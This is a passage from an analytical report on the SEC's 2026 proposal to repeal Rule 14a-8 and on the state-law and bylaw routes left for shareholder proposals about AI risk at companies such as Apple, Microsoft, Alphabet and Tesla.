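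Once the proxy materials go out, neither side has much reason to continue the lawsuit. BJ's printed the proposal and the parties ended the case the same day, and Fonds des Missions gave up thirteen days after it lost. After As You Sow filed its amended complaint on May 8 (Climate Litigation Database, *As You Sow v. Chubb Ltd*), only the Chubb case seemed likely to produce a fuller ruling. SEC staff, by contrast, answered hundreds of requests a year at almost no cost to proponents.

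SEC Chairman Paul Atkins defended the new approach in July 2026 by noting that proponents had sued over less than 4% of the proposals that companies gave notice they would exclude, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore. But some proponents with good cases can't afford to sue. Four of the six who sued got their proposal printed or won disclosure. The cases brought were probably among the strongest, so the other exclusions would have failed less often in court, but some likely would have failed. The system gives a well-funded proponent a reasoned decision and often a quick settlement. Most of the groups that file AI proposals were better served by a short SEC staff letter, which cost them almost nothing.

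## The SEC's 2026 proposal to repeal Rule 14a-8

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that proponents sued to enforce that year. If the proposal is adopted, no federal rule will require a company to include a shareholder's request for an AI report in its proxy statement, and proponents will have no such rule to enforce in federal court. The same release would let management vote more of the proxies it holds against proposals it leaves off its proxy card. A companion release would stop shareholders from using the SEC's filing system for letters urging other shareholders how to vote. None of these changes had taken effect as of early December 2026.

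### What the SEC proposed

The SEC's main release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would delete Rule 14a-8 for every company, including investment funds, and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, denied that the SEC was trying to "silence shareholders". Shareholders could still make proposals where state law allows it.

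In 2022 the SEC had moved in the opposite direction, proposing to narrow three of the grounds on which companies may omit proposals: substantial implementation, duplication and resubmission. It withdrew that plan in 2025 along with other unfinished rules (Romanek, *The SEC Withdraws Its Shareholder Proposal Rule Proposal*). The commissioners who wrote the 2022 plan and those who raised the ownership thresholds in 2020 disagreed about most of the rule, but both groups assumed the SEC had the power to write it. The current SEC says it never had that power, and that the rule is bad policy even if it is lawful.

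### Whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC prescribe rules on soliciting proxies as "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The section does not mention shareholder proposals. The SEC's argument against its own rule has three premises:

1. Section 14(a) gives the SEC power over the solicitation of proxies.
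2. State law decides which matters shareholders may put to a vote, and Congress has not authorized the SEC to decide this.
3. Rule 14a-8 decides it anyway, by separating the proposals a company must print from those it may omit.

Section 14(a) gives the SEC power over proxy solicitation, but people disagree over whether that power goes beyond making sure that shareholders get honest information. The best precedent for a narrow reading is Business Roundtable v. SEC (1990). In 1988 the SEC had barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting power, for example by issuing new stock with extra votes. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down that rule. It held that the SEC was trying to control how companies divide power among their shareholders, and that section 14(a) deals almost entirely with disclosure.

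The judges did not say that the section covers only disclosure, however. They suggested that the SEC might defend another rule, which requires proxy cards to let shareholders withhold their votes from a single board nominee, as a limit on management's power to set the voting agenda. Rule 14a-8 fits that description well, because management writes the card on which nearly everyone votes and the rule stops management from leaving off a matter it knows will come up. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Rule 14a-8, unlike the rule on nominees, requires the SEC to judge which subjects are suitable for a vote.

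SEC v. Transamerica (1947) was an early court case on how the rule relates to state law. John Gilbert, who owned 17 of the company's roughly 9.9 million shares, wanted shareholders to vote on electing the outside auditor and on some points of procedure. Transamerica refused to print his proposals, relying partly on a bylaw that let shareholders change the bylaws only if the meeting notice, which management wrote, mentioned the change. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware ruled for the SEC. It found Gilbert's subjects proper under Delaware law and held that the company could not use its bylaw to defeat Congress's aim of a "fair opportunity for the operation of corporate suffrage".

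In that case state law determined what shareholders could vote on, and the federal rule determined what management had to print. The rule still formally works this way, since a company may omit a proposal that is not a proper subject under state law. But over the years, SEC releases and staff bulletins have added tests for ordinary business, significant social policy and micromanagement. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that many observers see the result as a body of federal common law on what shareholders may propose. The dispute over Apple's AI proposal supports this view. Both sides quoted the SEC's 1998 release at length, and neither needed to ask what was allowed under the law of California, where Apple is incorporated.

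Defenders of the rule can reply that an exclusion only ends the company's duty to print a proposal. The shareholder may still raise the subject at the meeting, so the SEC is not deciding what shareholders may vote on. That is formally correct, but a proposal left off the proxy card can lose nearly all its votes, as Amazon's floor proposal did, so the SEC's tests greatly affect what shareholders can decide in practice. Without the rule, though, management's choices would have the same effect unless state law or the bylaws prevented it.

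Two years after Business Roundtable, the D.C. Circuit decided Roosevelt v. Du Pont. A shareholder wanted DuPont to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals faster. The court held that she had a right to sue, but let the company omit her proposal as ordinary business. Judge Ginsburg called access to management's proxy materials "a right informational in character" that properly derived from section 14(a). The court had tied that section closely to disclosure in Business Roundtable, and here it treated Rule 14a-8 as a disclosure rule. Roosevelt is still an imperfect precedent, because the court was deciding who could enforce the rule and did not have to decide whether the SEC could write it.

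Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the SEC in November that three appeals court rulings, from 1947, 1970 and 1992, had upheld the agency's power. The group's director of securities policy, Benjamin Schiffrin, accused the SEC of "flippantly" disregarding the cases by saying it disagreed with them, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes* (2026). The 1970 ruling, which concerned Dow Chemical's sale of napalm, slightly weakens his list because it lost its force as precedent when the Supreme Court vacated it as moot in 1972.

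Opponents of the rule also have a textual argument. In 2010 Congress amended section 14(a) to expressly authorize the SEC to require companies to include shareholders' board nominees in their proxy materials. If Congress had thought the section already let the SEC require companies to include shareholders' nominees or proposals, it would not have needed the amendment. The rule's defenders can answer that Congress may only have wanted to end doubt about nominees, and that it left Rule 14a-8 unchanged when the rule had been in force for 68 years.

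A court would decide for itself whether the SEC has authority for the rule. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the SEC's new view carries no special weight. The Supreme Court did say that an agency's reading deserves particular respect when it dates from soon after the statute and has stayed consistent. The SEC adopted the shareholder proposal rule eight years after the 1934 Act and stood by its authority for more than 80 years. On balance, the precedents support the SEC's power to have such a rule, but they give much less support to the tests the agency has attached to it.

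The legal ground for repeal affects how Rule 14a-8 could return. A later commission could readopt the rule if the SEC repealed it on policy grounds alone, but only Congress could bring it back if the courts agreed that section 14(a) never permitted it.

### The policy argument and the $39.6 million

The SEC argues on policy grounds that many of the original justifications for Rule 14a-8 lack support in practice or are less persuasive today, and that the rule has had unintended consequences. According to the agency, the rule has become a means of influencing dealings between companies and shareholders in ways that don't match its original purpose, makes the SEC judge questions of state law, and has discouraged states and companies from writing their own rules.

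The complaint about dealings between companies and shareholders probably refers in part to negotiated withdrawals. The rule was originally meant to inform shareholders before they voted, and a withdrawn proposal never reaches them. Proponents regard negotiated withdrawals as one of the rule's main benefits. One led UnitedHealth to publish its AI governance arrangements, though the proponent would probably have lost a vote.

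The burden of judging state law is a weaker reason for repeal than it was, because SEC staff had already stopped answering companies' requests a month before the SEC proposed the repeal. Atkins responds that keeping the rule would still draw the SEC into questions of state law whenever it adjusted a threshold or defined ordinary business. He also argues that states now compete to attract companies and would write sensible rules if the federal one were gone. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports a worry among market participants that states would instead engage in a "race to bottom".

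McRitchie cites the SEC's estimate that repeal would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. That works out to about 800 proposals a year, close to Mayer Brown's estimate of 789 for 2026. The cost is small for the companies that receive AI proposals. At $49,000 each, the six proposals on Microsoft's 2025 ballot would have cost $294,000, less than a hundredth of a cent per share voted.

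The saving could also be offset by new costs. Atkins expects that more shareholders might send out their own proxy materials after a repeal. If a mailing to a million shareholders costs $2 million, twenty such mailings would use up the whole year's saving. Proponents would pay for them, and the companies would probably spend money on replies. Few proponents could afford this, so most proposals would more likely disappear, and the saving would then have to be weighed against the value of those proposals.

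McRitchie writes that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He files shareholder proposals and opposes the repeal, but his post collects the evidence that others sent to the SEC, including two studies of share prices.

Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe studied governance proposals that narrowly passed or failed. A company where a proposal won 51% of the vote should be much like one where a proposal won 49%, and investors cannot predict such a close result, so any difference in how the share prices move after the vote is likely to come from the result. Passing a proposal raised the share price by 1.3% more than the market's movement would explain. Boards adopt only some of the proposals that pass, so the gain for each one adopted was larger, about 2.8%.

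A gain of 1.3% at a company worth $10 billion is $130 million, more than three times what the SEC estimates all companies together would save in a year. But the study covers only close votes on governance proposals, such as those to remove takeover defenses, so it gives no estimate for a proposal that wins 10% or 30% of the vote. No AI proposal has passed, so nobody can apply this method to proposals for AI reports.

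An SEC staff study of proxy access examined how share prices reacted in November 2014, when New York City's pension funds announced that they had filed proxy access proposals at 75 companies. It found that the targeted companies' share prices rose 0.53% more than expected. The result shows that investors welcomed the campaign and saw value in the proposals before anyone had voted, but it depends on one announcement about one right that large investors wanted.

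Other research, however, suggests that investors expected some proposals to do more harm than good. John Matsusaka, Oguz Ozbas and Irene Yi found that share prices tended to rise when SEC staff issued no-action letters letting companies omit proposals. The studies are compatible, since proposals that win about half the vote are likely to be better than those that companies fight hardest to exclude. Together, they support neither the assumption that proposals have no benefit nor the claim that proposals in general pay for themselves.

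Share prices are also a poor measure of much of what social proposals seek. Green America's *Don't Let the SEC Silence Shareholders* (2026), a comment letter the advocacy group asked investors to sign, credits proposals with spreading the practice of tracking and disclosing greenhouse gas emissions. An AI report might help investors avoid a loss years later or reduce harm to people who own no stock, and an event study would miss both benefits.

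The SEC's failure to value these benefits could matter in court because of a case that companies won in 2011. The Washington appeals court vacated an SEC rule that would have required companies to include certain shareholders' board nominees in their proxy materials. The court faulted the agency for failing to support its predictions, contradicting itself and not answering substantial problems that commenters raised, according to Justia's summary of *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011). It also objected that the SEC had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it couldn't. Investors could now make the same complaint about benefits. The US Chamber of Commerce, which helped bring the 2011 case, filed a comment letter on the repeal, *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation* (2026).

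This objection counters only the policy ground for repeal. If a court agreed that the SEC had no power to adopt Rule 14a-8, the agency would have to drop the rule regardless of its value to shareholders.

### How management could vote on proposals it leaves out

Rule 14a-4 controls what management may do with the proxies it collects. The SEC set clearer limits on discretionary voting authority in 1998, in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules on Shareholder Proposals*. Under the current rule, a company that receives a proposal on time loses that authority if the proponent sends separate proxy materials to holders of enough shares to pass it. The proposed amendment would remove this limit. WilmerHale lists what a company would have to do instead:

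- describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement and disclose how it intends to vote
- refer to that passage on the proxy card
- print a box on the card that shareholders can tick to stop the company from voting their shares on omitted proposals

Suppose a company with 100 million votes leaves a request for an AI risk report out of its proxy statement, and the proponent raises it at the meeting instead. Management holds proxies for 80 million votes. Holders of 5 million of those tick the box that denies management discretion over their votes. Management may vote the other 75 million as it likes, and it votes them all against the request, including those of shareholders who would have supported it but did not notice the box.

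Ticking the box only keeps those shares out of the count, so shareholders who want to vote for the report have to do so at the meeting or on the proponent's card, if there is one.

The table compares the possible results, assuming that 30% of the shares voted by proxy would have favored the report if the company had printed the proposal. In the cases where the proponent sends out a proxy card, the card brings in 15 million more votes, all in favor.

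| What the company and the proponent do | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company prints the proposal on its card | 24 | 56 | 30.0% |
| Company omits it, proponent sends no card | 0 | 75 | 0.0% |
| Company omits it, proponent sends a card, current rule | 15 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Company omits it, proponent sends a card, proposed rule | 15 | 75 | 16.7% |

Under the current rule, a company that omitted the proposal from its proxy card could lose the vote to holders of 15% of its shares if its bylaws counted only votes for and against. The company would be much safer printing the proposal on its own card and letting everyone vote. In 2024, the unions at Warrior Met Coal used this risk to get their five proposals onto the company's card.

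The SEC considers the pressure an unintended consequence, because neither the federal proxy rules nor existing state law requires companies to print such proposals. It also has a reasonable point about the count, since a result of 15 million to zero does not show what most investors wanted when holders of 80 million shares had no chance to vote. But the amendment would create the opposite distortion by treating a shareholder's silence as a vote for management's position. A company could avoid both distortions by printing the proposal, but it would no longer have much reason to.

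The box's design also favors management. One box would be enough for all omitted proposals, so shareholders could not let management vote their shares on an executive pay proposal but not on an AI proposal. The SEC's release lists two alternatives: a separate box for each proposal, and a reversed default under which management could presumably vote only the shares of people who agreed to it. Either would make the results more informative.

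The share of holders who tick the box might be much higher than 5%. Large fund managers vote under written policies and could decide to tick it at every company, and proxy advisors could recommend doing so. Individual investors are less likely to notice the box. Even a high figure would not provide the information that a vote now does. At Microsoft in 2025, holders of 1.34 billion shares voted for the human rights report. If the company had omitted the proposal under the amended rule and all those holders had ticked the box, official support would have been close to zero. Glass Lewis's 30% threshold would be of little use in judging that result.

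The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the SEC's argument about its own authority. If section 14(a) lets the agency require a company to describe an omitted proposal and print a box about it, it is not obvious why the agency could not also require boxes for voting for and against the proposal. The SEC could answer that its box concerns only the power a shareholder gives to management, while Rule 14a-8 goes further by deciding which subjects are suitable for proposals. But that is more an argument against the rule's exclusions than against requiring companies to print proposals.

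Atkins described the Rule 14a-4 amendments as independent of the repeal, so the SEC could adopt them and keep Rule 14a-8. Companies could then exclude an AI proposal with less risk, because a proponent who lost a dispute over exclusion could no longer neutralize management's proxies by mailing a separate card.

### Notices of exempt solicitation

Shareholders may urge others to vote a certain way without preparing a full proxy statement, as long as they do not ask for anyone's proxy. An investor who does this in writing and owns more than $5 million of the company's stock must file the material with the SEC as a notice of exempt solicitation. The filing lets all shareholders see what a large holder is telling some of them.

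Smaller investors began filing notices voluntarily. A notice appears on EDGAR beside the company's own filings, where professional investors look, and it has no 500-word limit. Proponents could therefore use one to answer a board's statement in opposition, which they see only after they have written their proposals. Investor Advocates for Social Justice filed one in 2026 to support the human rights proposal at Microsoft.

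According to WilmerHale, SEC staff announced in January 2026 that they would object to voluntary notices, citing abuses. The investors at Microsoft could presumably still file because at least one of them held more than $5 million of stock, but a group made up only of small Catholic orders could not.

The companion release would eliminate "the requirement and the ability" to submit the notices (SEC, 2026). It would also make several technical changes, such as cutting the minimum time for a company to ask brokers how many of their clients hold its stock from 20 business days to five.

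Investors could still campaign through email, their own websites and the press, but they would lose the one place where every shareholder could find both sides' arguments. Microsoft could still file a supplement to its proxy statement, as it did a month before the 2025 vote, but its critics could reply in the same system only by preparing their own proxy solicitation. The SEC and the public would also no longer see what the largest holders write to other investors before a vote. This loss is unrelated to the abuses staff cited, which concerned voluntary notices.

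### The timetable, Congress and the courts

The comment period closed on November 20, 2026. Within a week of the announcement, the SEC had received letters from Trillium, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and ICCR, which have all filed AI proposals. The commissioners had not held a final vote by December 1, and Behar (2026) argued against the pending decision in *As You Sow CEO*, an opinion article published the next day.

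McRitchie thinks the vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, possibly after investors have already submitted proposals. Amazon's shareholders, for example, have until about December 10 to submit proposals for its next meeting. If the repeal took effect in February, it could end Amazon's duty to print proposals that investors had filed correctly two months earlier. McRitchie wants the SEC to apply the current rule to every proposal already submitted, and to delay the repeal until states have workable rules of their own.

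He also asks members of Congress to write to Atkins, hold hearings before a final vote, and prepare to overturn the repeal. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority of each chamber can disapprove a new rule, but the president must sign the resolution or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). That gives opponents of the repeal control over hearings and a chance to pass a resolution, but far too few votes to override a veto by the president who appointed Atkins.

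Congress could instead add a right to make proposals to the Exchange Act, though the bill would face the same veto. A statute would answer the SEC's objection, made by Atkins, that Congress never granted the authority. McRitchie notes that even some supporters of the repeal favor a federal statute.

Experts interviewed by Webb and Gambetta said that a lawsuit could pause the repeal. To get a pause, opponents would have to meet much the same test as the pension fund that won its injunction against BJ's. ICCR sued over the 2020 amendments in 2021, and the federal district court in Washington dismissed the case in 2025. Without a pause, a lawsuit over the repeal that took as long would leave investors without the federal rule for about four proxy seasons before the first ruling.

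## State law and company bylaws: who could file an AI proposal without the federal rule

If the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8, an investor who wants a vote on AI risk will depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated and on the company's charter and bylaws. The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state, and shareholders normally have to approve changes to it. The bylaws set the rules for meetings and elections, and at most large companies the board can amend them without a shareholder vote.

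A company can incorporate in a state where it does little business, and more than two-thirds of S&P 500 companies have chosen Delaware. Delaware law would therefore govern most disputes over AI proposals, but not those at Apple, which is incorporated in California, or Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington.

### The right to a vote and a place on the company's card

Most states recognize a right to introduce some kinds of proposal at a shareholder meeting, according to Ising and colleagues. But that right alone does not put the proposal on the company's proxy card, and a valid proposal that isn't on the card can get almost no votes. This happened to the Amazon warehouse worker's request for a council on AI.

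Nearly all large companies have an "advance notice" bylaw, which requires a shareholder who wants to raise a proposal from the floor to notify the company months before the meeting and provide information about the proponent. A board that wants fewer proposals can require more information or set an earlier deadline, although a court can strike down terms that go too far.

SEC rules adopted in 2021 improved the chances of proponents who can afford to mail separate proxy materials. The proponent's card can now list the company's own board nominees beside the proposal, so a shareholder who returns only that card can still vote in the director election. Ising and colleagues call this a loophole and want the SEC to close it.

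### Whether Delaware shareholders can vote on a request

Nearly every AI proposal is precatory (non-binding), so the main question under Delaware law is whether shareholders have a right to vote on requests. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins raised this question in an October 2025 speech in Delaware, *Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal* (Atkins, 2025).

Atkins relied on the federal rule's exclusion for proposals that are improper under state law. He argued that if neither Delaware law nor a company's own documents give shareholders a right to vote on requests, the company can leave them all out. The company would need a lawyer's opinion that Delaware law supports the exclusion, and he had "high confidence" that SEC staff would accept the argument. The law firm Davis Polk's *Chairman Atkins' bid to reframe shareholder proposals puts Delaware in the crosshairs* (2025)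 called the speech an "opening move."

The legal theory came from Kyle Pinder, a partner at a Delaware law firm. In his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Reframing Precatory Stockholder Proposals Under Delaware Law* (2025), he finds that Delaware shareholders may vote only on the election of directors, matters that the law, charter or bylaws give them, and whatever the board chooses to submit, so they have no right to vote on requests that a shareholder forces onto the agenda. He concludes that they have no right to propose such requests either, since a right to propose something depends on a right to vote on it. Pinder (2026), in *The Non-Binding Bind*, adds that a company may therefore regulate such proposals in its bylaws.

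Fisch, Haan and two other law professors answered in *Stockholder Proposals* that Pinder had Delaware law backwards. They point out that the statute gives management of the company to the board, so shareholders who want the board to act have to ask. The professors also rely on section 211, which allows an annual meeting to transact any "proper business", and section 121, which gives shareholders powers incidental to their express ones.

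The professors' best example is the nomination of directors. The statute does not expressly let shareholders nominate anyone, but Delaware courts recognize the right because the power to elect directors would mean little without it. The professors also note that only the board can begin an amendment to the charter, so the most that shareholders can do as a body is pass a request for one.

There is little case law on this question. In 1987 a conservative foundation sought Chevron's shareholder list, partly to campaign for a request to the board. Chevron objected that the resolution would not be binding, but Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases, held that this did not make it improper. The ruling supports the professors' argument, but it concerned access to a list and did not decide whether a board must hold a vote. The professors also cite Auer v. Dressler (1954), in which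 New York's highest court found an advisory resolution proper for a special meeting, though that decision does not bind Delaware judges.

At an SEC roundtable in 2007, two Delaware authorities had already disagreed about precatory proposals. Leo Strine, then a Chancery judge and later the state's chief justice, mocked them, saying that "In Delaware, [we] vote on real things," but added that Delaware was fine with the SEC's practice. Frank Balotti, a leading Delaware lawyer, thought section 211 authorized them.

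Salvatore Saltarelli, a New York lawyer, argues in a post for Oxford Law Blogs that shareholders have a right to a vote on a request as long as it has a "reasonably conceivable relationship" to the company's business. A request for a report on the risks of a company's own AI products would easily pass that test.

The professors have the stronger argument that shareholders may properly vote on a request, since Pinder identifies a missing authorization, not a prohibition. Pinder's argument is stronger when the board refuses to hold the vote, because no Delaware court has ordered one on a precatory proposal. Even if the professors are right on both points, that would not put an AI proposal on the company's proxy card, since Saltarelli himself says that federal rules govern the card.

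Delaware's Supreme Court could answer the question quickly. In 2008 the SEC asked it about a binding bylaw that would have made the software company CA reimburse some shareholders for the cost of contesting board elections, and the court replied in 20 days. It held that the bylaw was a proper subject for a shareholder vote but would be unlawful if adopted, because it could force directors to make payments that breached their duty to the company. The SEC has not sent the court another question since.

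No company took up the SEC staff's offer to rule on the state-law ground for excluding proposals in the 2026 season, probably because they saw little to gain. Their lawyers would have had to sign an opinion on an unsettled point, and a lawsuit could have led to a ruling unfavorable to every Delaware company.

### Delaware's draft replacement

The Corporation Law Council, the group of Delaware lawyers that drafts most changes to the state's corporate law, has proposed a statute that would largely end the dispute. Its *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026), released on November 9, sets out a limited right to file precatory proposals and have the company print them. The statute would take effect only if the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8.

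| Company's market value | Precatory proposals per annual meeting |
|---|---|
| $100 billion or more | Up to three |
| $50 billion to under $100 billion | Up to two |
| $30 billion to under $50 billion | One |
| Under $30 billion | None |

A proponent would need $250,000 of stock, or $1 million together with up to nine co-filers. The holding period is one year (Hunter 2026, *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game*). The federal rule requires $25,000 for the same period. Families that own stock directly typically hold about $15,000 (Sautter and Baheti 2026, *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*), so very few individuals would qualify alone.

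If more proposals qualified than the company had places for, the places would go to the proponents and co-filers with the most stock. Alphabet and Meta together had twenty shareholder proposals in 2026 and would have at most six under the draft. A Catholic order's request about AI surveillance could meet the $250,000 test and still lose its place to a pension fund's request for an independent chair. Smaller investors would need a large partner. Recruiting dozens of small ones would not help, because the draft would count only nine co-filers, and Microsoft's human rights proposal, for example, had 55.

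Another advantage of the draft for AI proposals is that a large investor would probably not have to argue over whether AI is ordinary business, as the AFL-CIO did at Apple, because the council describes the draft's requirements as clear and "primarily procedural". Only the proponent could challenge how the company applied the statute, and it would have to sue within 30 days of the company's notice of which proposals it had accepted.

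Newly public companies would have a five-year grace period unless their charters set an earlier date. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its shareholders might have to wait until the 2032 annual meeting. Under the federal rule, their first realistic opportunity would be the 2028 meeting.

A company that had been public for five years could also opt out of precatory proposals entirely, but only if each class of voting stock approved separately. This protection would be unusually strong at Alphabet and Meta, because the founders could not approve the opt-out with their ten-vote shares alone. They would also need the approval of the Class A stockholders, who are mostly outside investors.

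The draft also bars companies from creating other routes for precatory proposals in their charters or bylaws, or from adding conditions of their own. A Delaware company worth $20 billion could not offer its shareholders such a route even if both the board and the shareholders wanted one. This is the hardest part of the draft to defend, because a company that wants to hear from its shareholders would bear the cost alone. The council argues that uniform rules would spare everyone the expense of developing alternatives. Many companies that use AI in hiring, lending or medical decisions are worth less than $30 billion, and their shareholders would lose the right to ask about that use.

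The council says it wants shareholders to keep using non-binding proposals instead of "more drastic alternatives", such as campaigns against directors. Fisch and colleagues also warn that abolishing such proposals could push shareholders toward those alternatives. At most companies under $30 billion, though, the draft would leave shareholders with just those alternatives.

The council will take comments until January 8, 2027, and then revise the draft. The revised draft needs approval from the Delaware State Bar Association before it goes to the legislature, whose session ends in June. The rules are meant to be in place for the 2028 proxy season. If the SEC's repeal takes effect early in 2027, investors could spend a season with neither the federal rule nor a Delaware one. The disagreement between Pinder and the professors would matter most during that gap.

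### The Texas thresholds

Texas already has a law. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, in force since September 1, 2025, a listed Texas corporation can require anyone who submits a proposal to meet three conditions:

- hold voting shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares if that is less
- have held them for at least six months before the meeting
- solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power

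The 3% option helps only at companies worth less than about $33 million, where 3% of the stock is worth less than $1 million. The $1 million minimum is 500 times the federal minimum for someone who has held stock for three years, and 40 times the minimum for a one-year holder. For most investors, the larger obstacle is the solicitation requirement, which a shareholder must meet to present a proposal at all. Its threshold is a third higher than the one the unions had to reach at Warrior Met Coal.

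According to Fenwick's *Texas Adopts Law Permitting Limits on Shareholder Proposals* (2025), the Texas law applies only if a company has its principal office in Texas or lists its shares on a Texas-based exchange, and has put the requirement in its governing documents. The board can do this just by amending the bylaws, so a shareholder who qualifies now may not qualify a few months later. Haynes Boone notes that board nominations are exempt, so an investor worried about AI safety could nominate a director without meeting the law's thresholds but would have to meet them to propose a report.

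Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are the prominent AI developers incorporated in Texas, and both have their headquarters there. Tesla already requires shareholders to own 3% of its stock, worth about $42 billion, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf, the highest threshold a related law allows. Adopting that requirement did not put the separate proposal thresholds into force. Sautter and Baheti, who describe both provisions, do not report that Tesla has adopted the proposal thresholds.

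A company that has opted in must explain in its proxy statement how to submit a proposal and how holders can contact one another to combine their stock, according to Jackson Walker, a Texas law firm. Supporters of the law cite the right to combine stock. It keeps the process open to smaller investors and could lead to more thoughtful proposals, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill.

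Sautter and Baheti doubt that pooling works. Most individual investors hold stock through brokers, so they cannot identify other shareholders without the company's help. India lets small shareholders of listed companies join together to elect a director, but Sautter and Baheti say this right has remained largely theoretical because those shareholders cannot find each other. The Texas disclosure requirement might help investors find enough partners to reach $1 million, but they would still have to pay to solicit two-thirds of the votes.

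The solicitation rule would cost proponents most at companies with many small holders, where they might have a chance of winning. At a company whose founder held 60% of the votes, a proponent could cover most of the 67% by writing to the founder, who could then defeat the proposal.

It is uncertain whether a Texas company can use these thresholds while Rule 14a-8 remains in force. Atkins said in his speech that it can, because a proposal that fails the state's conditions is not a proper subject under state law. But federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the court in *Transamerica* ruled against a company that relied on its own bylaw. Repealing the rule would remove the conflict and leave the thresholds in full effect.

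Hunter reports that in November 2026 Democrats won the Texas governor's office, the state House, and the appeals court that reviews the state's business court. Republicans still control the state Senate, so a repeal of the law is unlikely for now.

### Microsoft's promise

Microsoft is the first large AI company to promise to keep taking shareholder proposals whatever the SEC does. It made the promise, which runs through 2027, in a September 2026 settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that filed the training data proposals, according to the corporate governance newsletter *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The group had filed a proposal asking companies to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot.

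The promise helps investors whom the group opposes on other subjects, including the Catholic orders behind the human rights proposal. If that proposal wins at least 15% of the vote on December 8, 2026, its supporters could file it again for the December 2027 meeting even if the SEC has repealed the rule by then.

Microsoft's promise ends after one more annual meeting, so a proposal that needs several years to build support would no longer be covered in 2028. The promise would also protect shareholders' access much less if the company could decide which proposals qualify, as it might once the federal tests are gone. Microsoft made the promise in a settlement with one group, so other shareholders would probably struggle to enforce it.

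The group filed the same proposal at Oracle and Procter & Gamble. It filed at Procter & Gamble before a May 1 deadline, months before the SEC proposed the repeal. Both companies printed the proposal in their 2026 proxy statements, so neither had settled as Microsoft did. Procter & Gamble set its vote for October 13.

### Bylaws as a substitute

Companies could go further than a temporary promise and write a right to file proposals into their bylaws. Ising and colleagues, who advise companies, call this "proposal access" and suggest objective conditions, such as a large minimum holding, a cap on the number of proposals and a bar on repeating unpopular ones. They advise against copying Rule 14a-8, partly because no one would settle disputes over subjects like ordinary business. A company can check the size of a shareholding in minutes, but that size doesn't show whether the shareholder's AI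 proposal is a good idea.

Proxy access for board candidates is the precedent for such bylaws. It spread company by company after a court struck down the SEC's rule on it in 2011. But investors won those bylaws largely by filing proposals under Rule 14a-8, which they could not use to seek proposal access after a repeal.

Shareholders could instead propose a binding bylaw. The 2008 ruling supports this for procedural bylaws, and a bylaw on how to file proposals seems to qualify. The proponents would have to pay for their own proxy campaign and win the vote, which often takes more than a simple majority of the votes cast. In Delaware, the council's draft would also forbid such a bylaw for precatory proposals.

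### Eight companies compared

The table assumes that the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8. All the publicly available routes also depend on a company's advance notice bylaw, which its board can usually change.

| Company | State of incorporation | Founder control | Special terms for proposals | Likely route for an AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | California | No | None under the Delaware or Texas rules | Floor proposal with the proponent's own proxy card |
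| Microsoft | Washington | No | Promise of access through 2027 | Company's card in 2027, then as at Apple |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Yes, about 53% of votes | Up to three proposals under the draft | Company's card from 2028, for large holders |
| Meta | Delaware | Yes, about 61% | Up to three under the draft | Company's card from 2028, for large holders |
| Amazon | Delaware | No | Up to three under the draft | Company's card from 2028, for large holders |
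| Palantir | Delaware | Yes, just under 50% | Up to three under the draft, if worth $100 billion | Company's card from 2028, for large holders |
| Tesla | Texas | No special founder shares | Board may adopt the $1 million and 67% rules | Proxy campaign by a large investor |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Yes, 50.1% | None until late 2031 under the draft, unless its charter allows | Private talks, or a vote from 2032 |

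The entries for 2028 depend on Delaware's legislature passing the draft in 2027 without major changes. Otherwise, the Delaware companies would be in much the same position as Apple, except that it would also be unclear whether a board must allow a vote on a request.

The repeal could affect Apple and Amazon very differently, even though they have similar shareholders. At Amazon, a pension fund with $250,000 of stock could compete for one of three places at almost no cost. At Apple, the same fund would have to mail its own materials, unless Apple's board or California's legislature offered a better option. Large unions and public pension funds could pay for such mailings at one or two companies a year, but hardly at every company where they now file proposals.

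These state-by-state differences may not last, because companies can reincorporate in another state. Nearly half of the companies that left Delaware in 2026 went to Texas, up from one in six two years earlier, according to Hunter. A move normally needs a shareholder vote, which outside holders at Amazon could defeat. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders probably have enough votes to approve a move themselves. If the company also had its headquarters in Texas, its board could then adopt the $1 million threshold without a shareholder vote. Delaware's class-by-class vote on opting out would protect outside holders only while the company stayed in Delaware.

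## What the cases show together: what wins votes, who casts them and what companies change

AI proposals at US companies have won anywhere from almost nothing to 43.3% of the vote, and none about the technology's risks has passed. Investors have been most willing to support requests for information, especially when the proponent could point to a gap at that company, and least willing to tell a board how to organize itself or what to sell. Average support has fallen sharply since 2024, partly because large holders changed their votes and partly because proponents filed different kinds of proposals.

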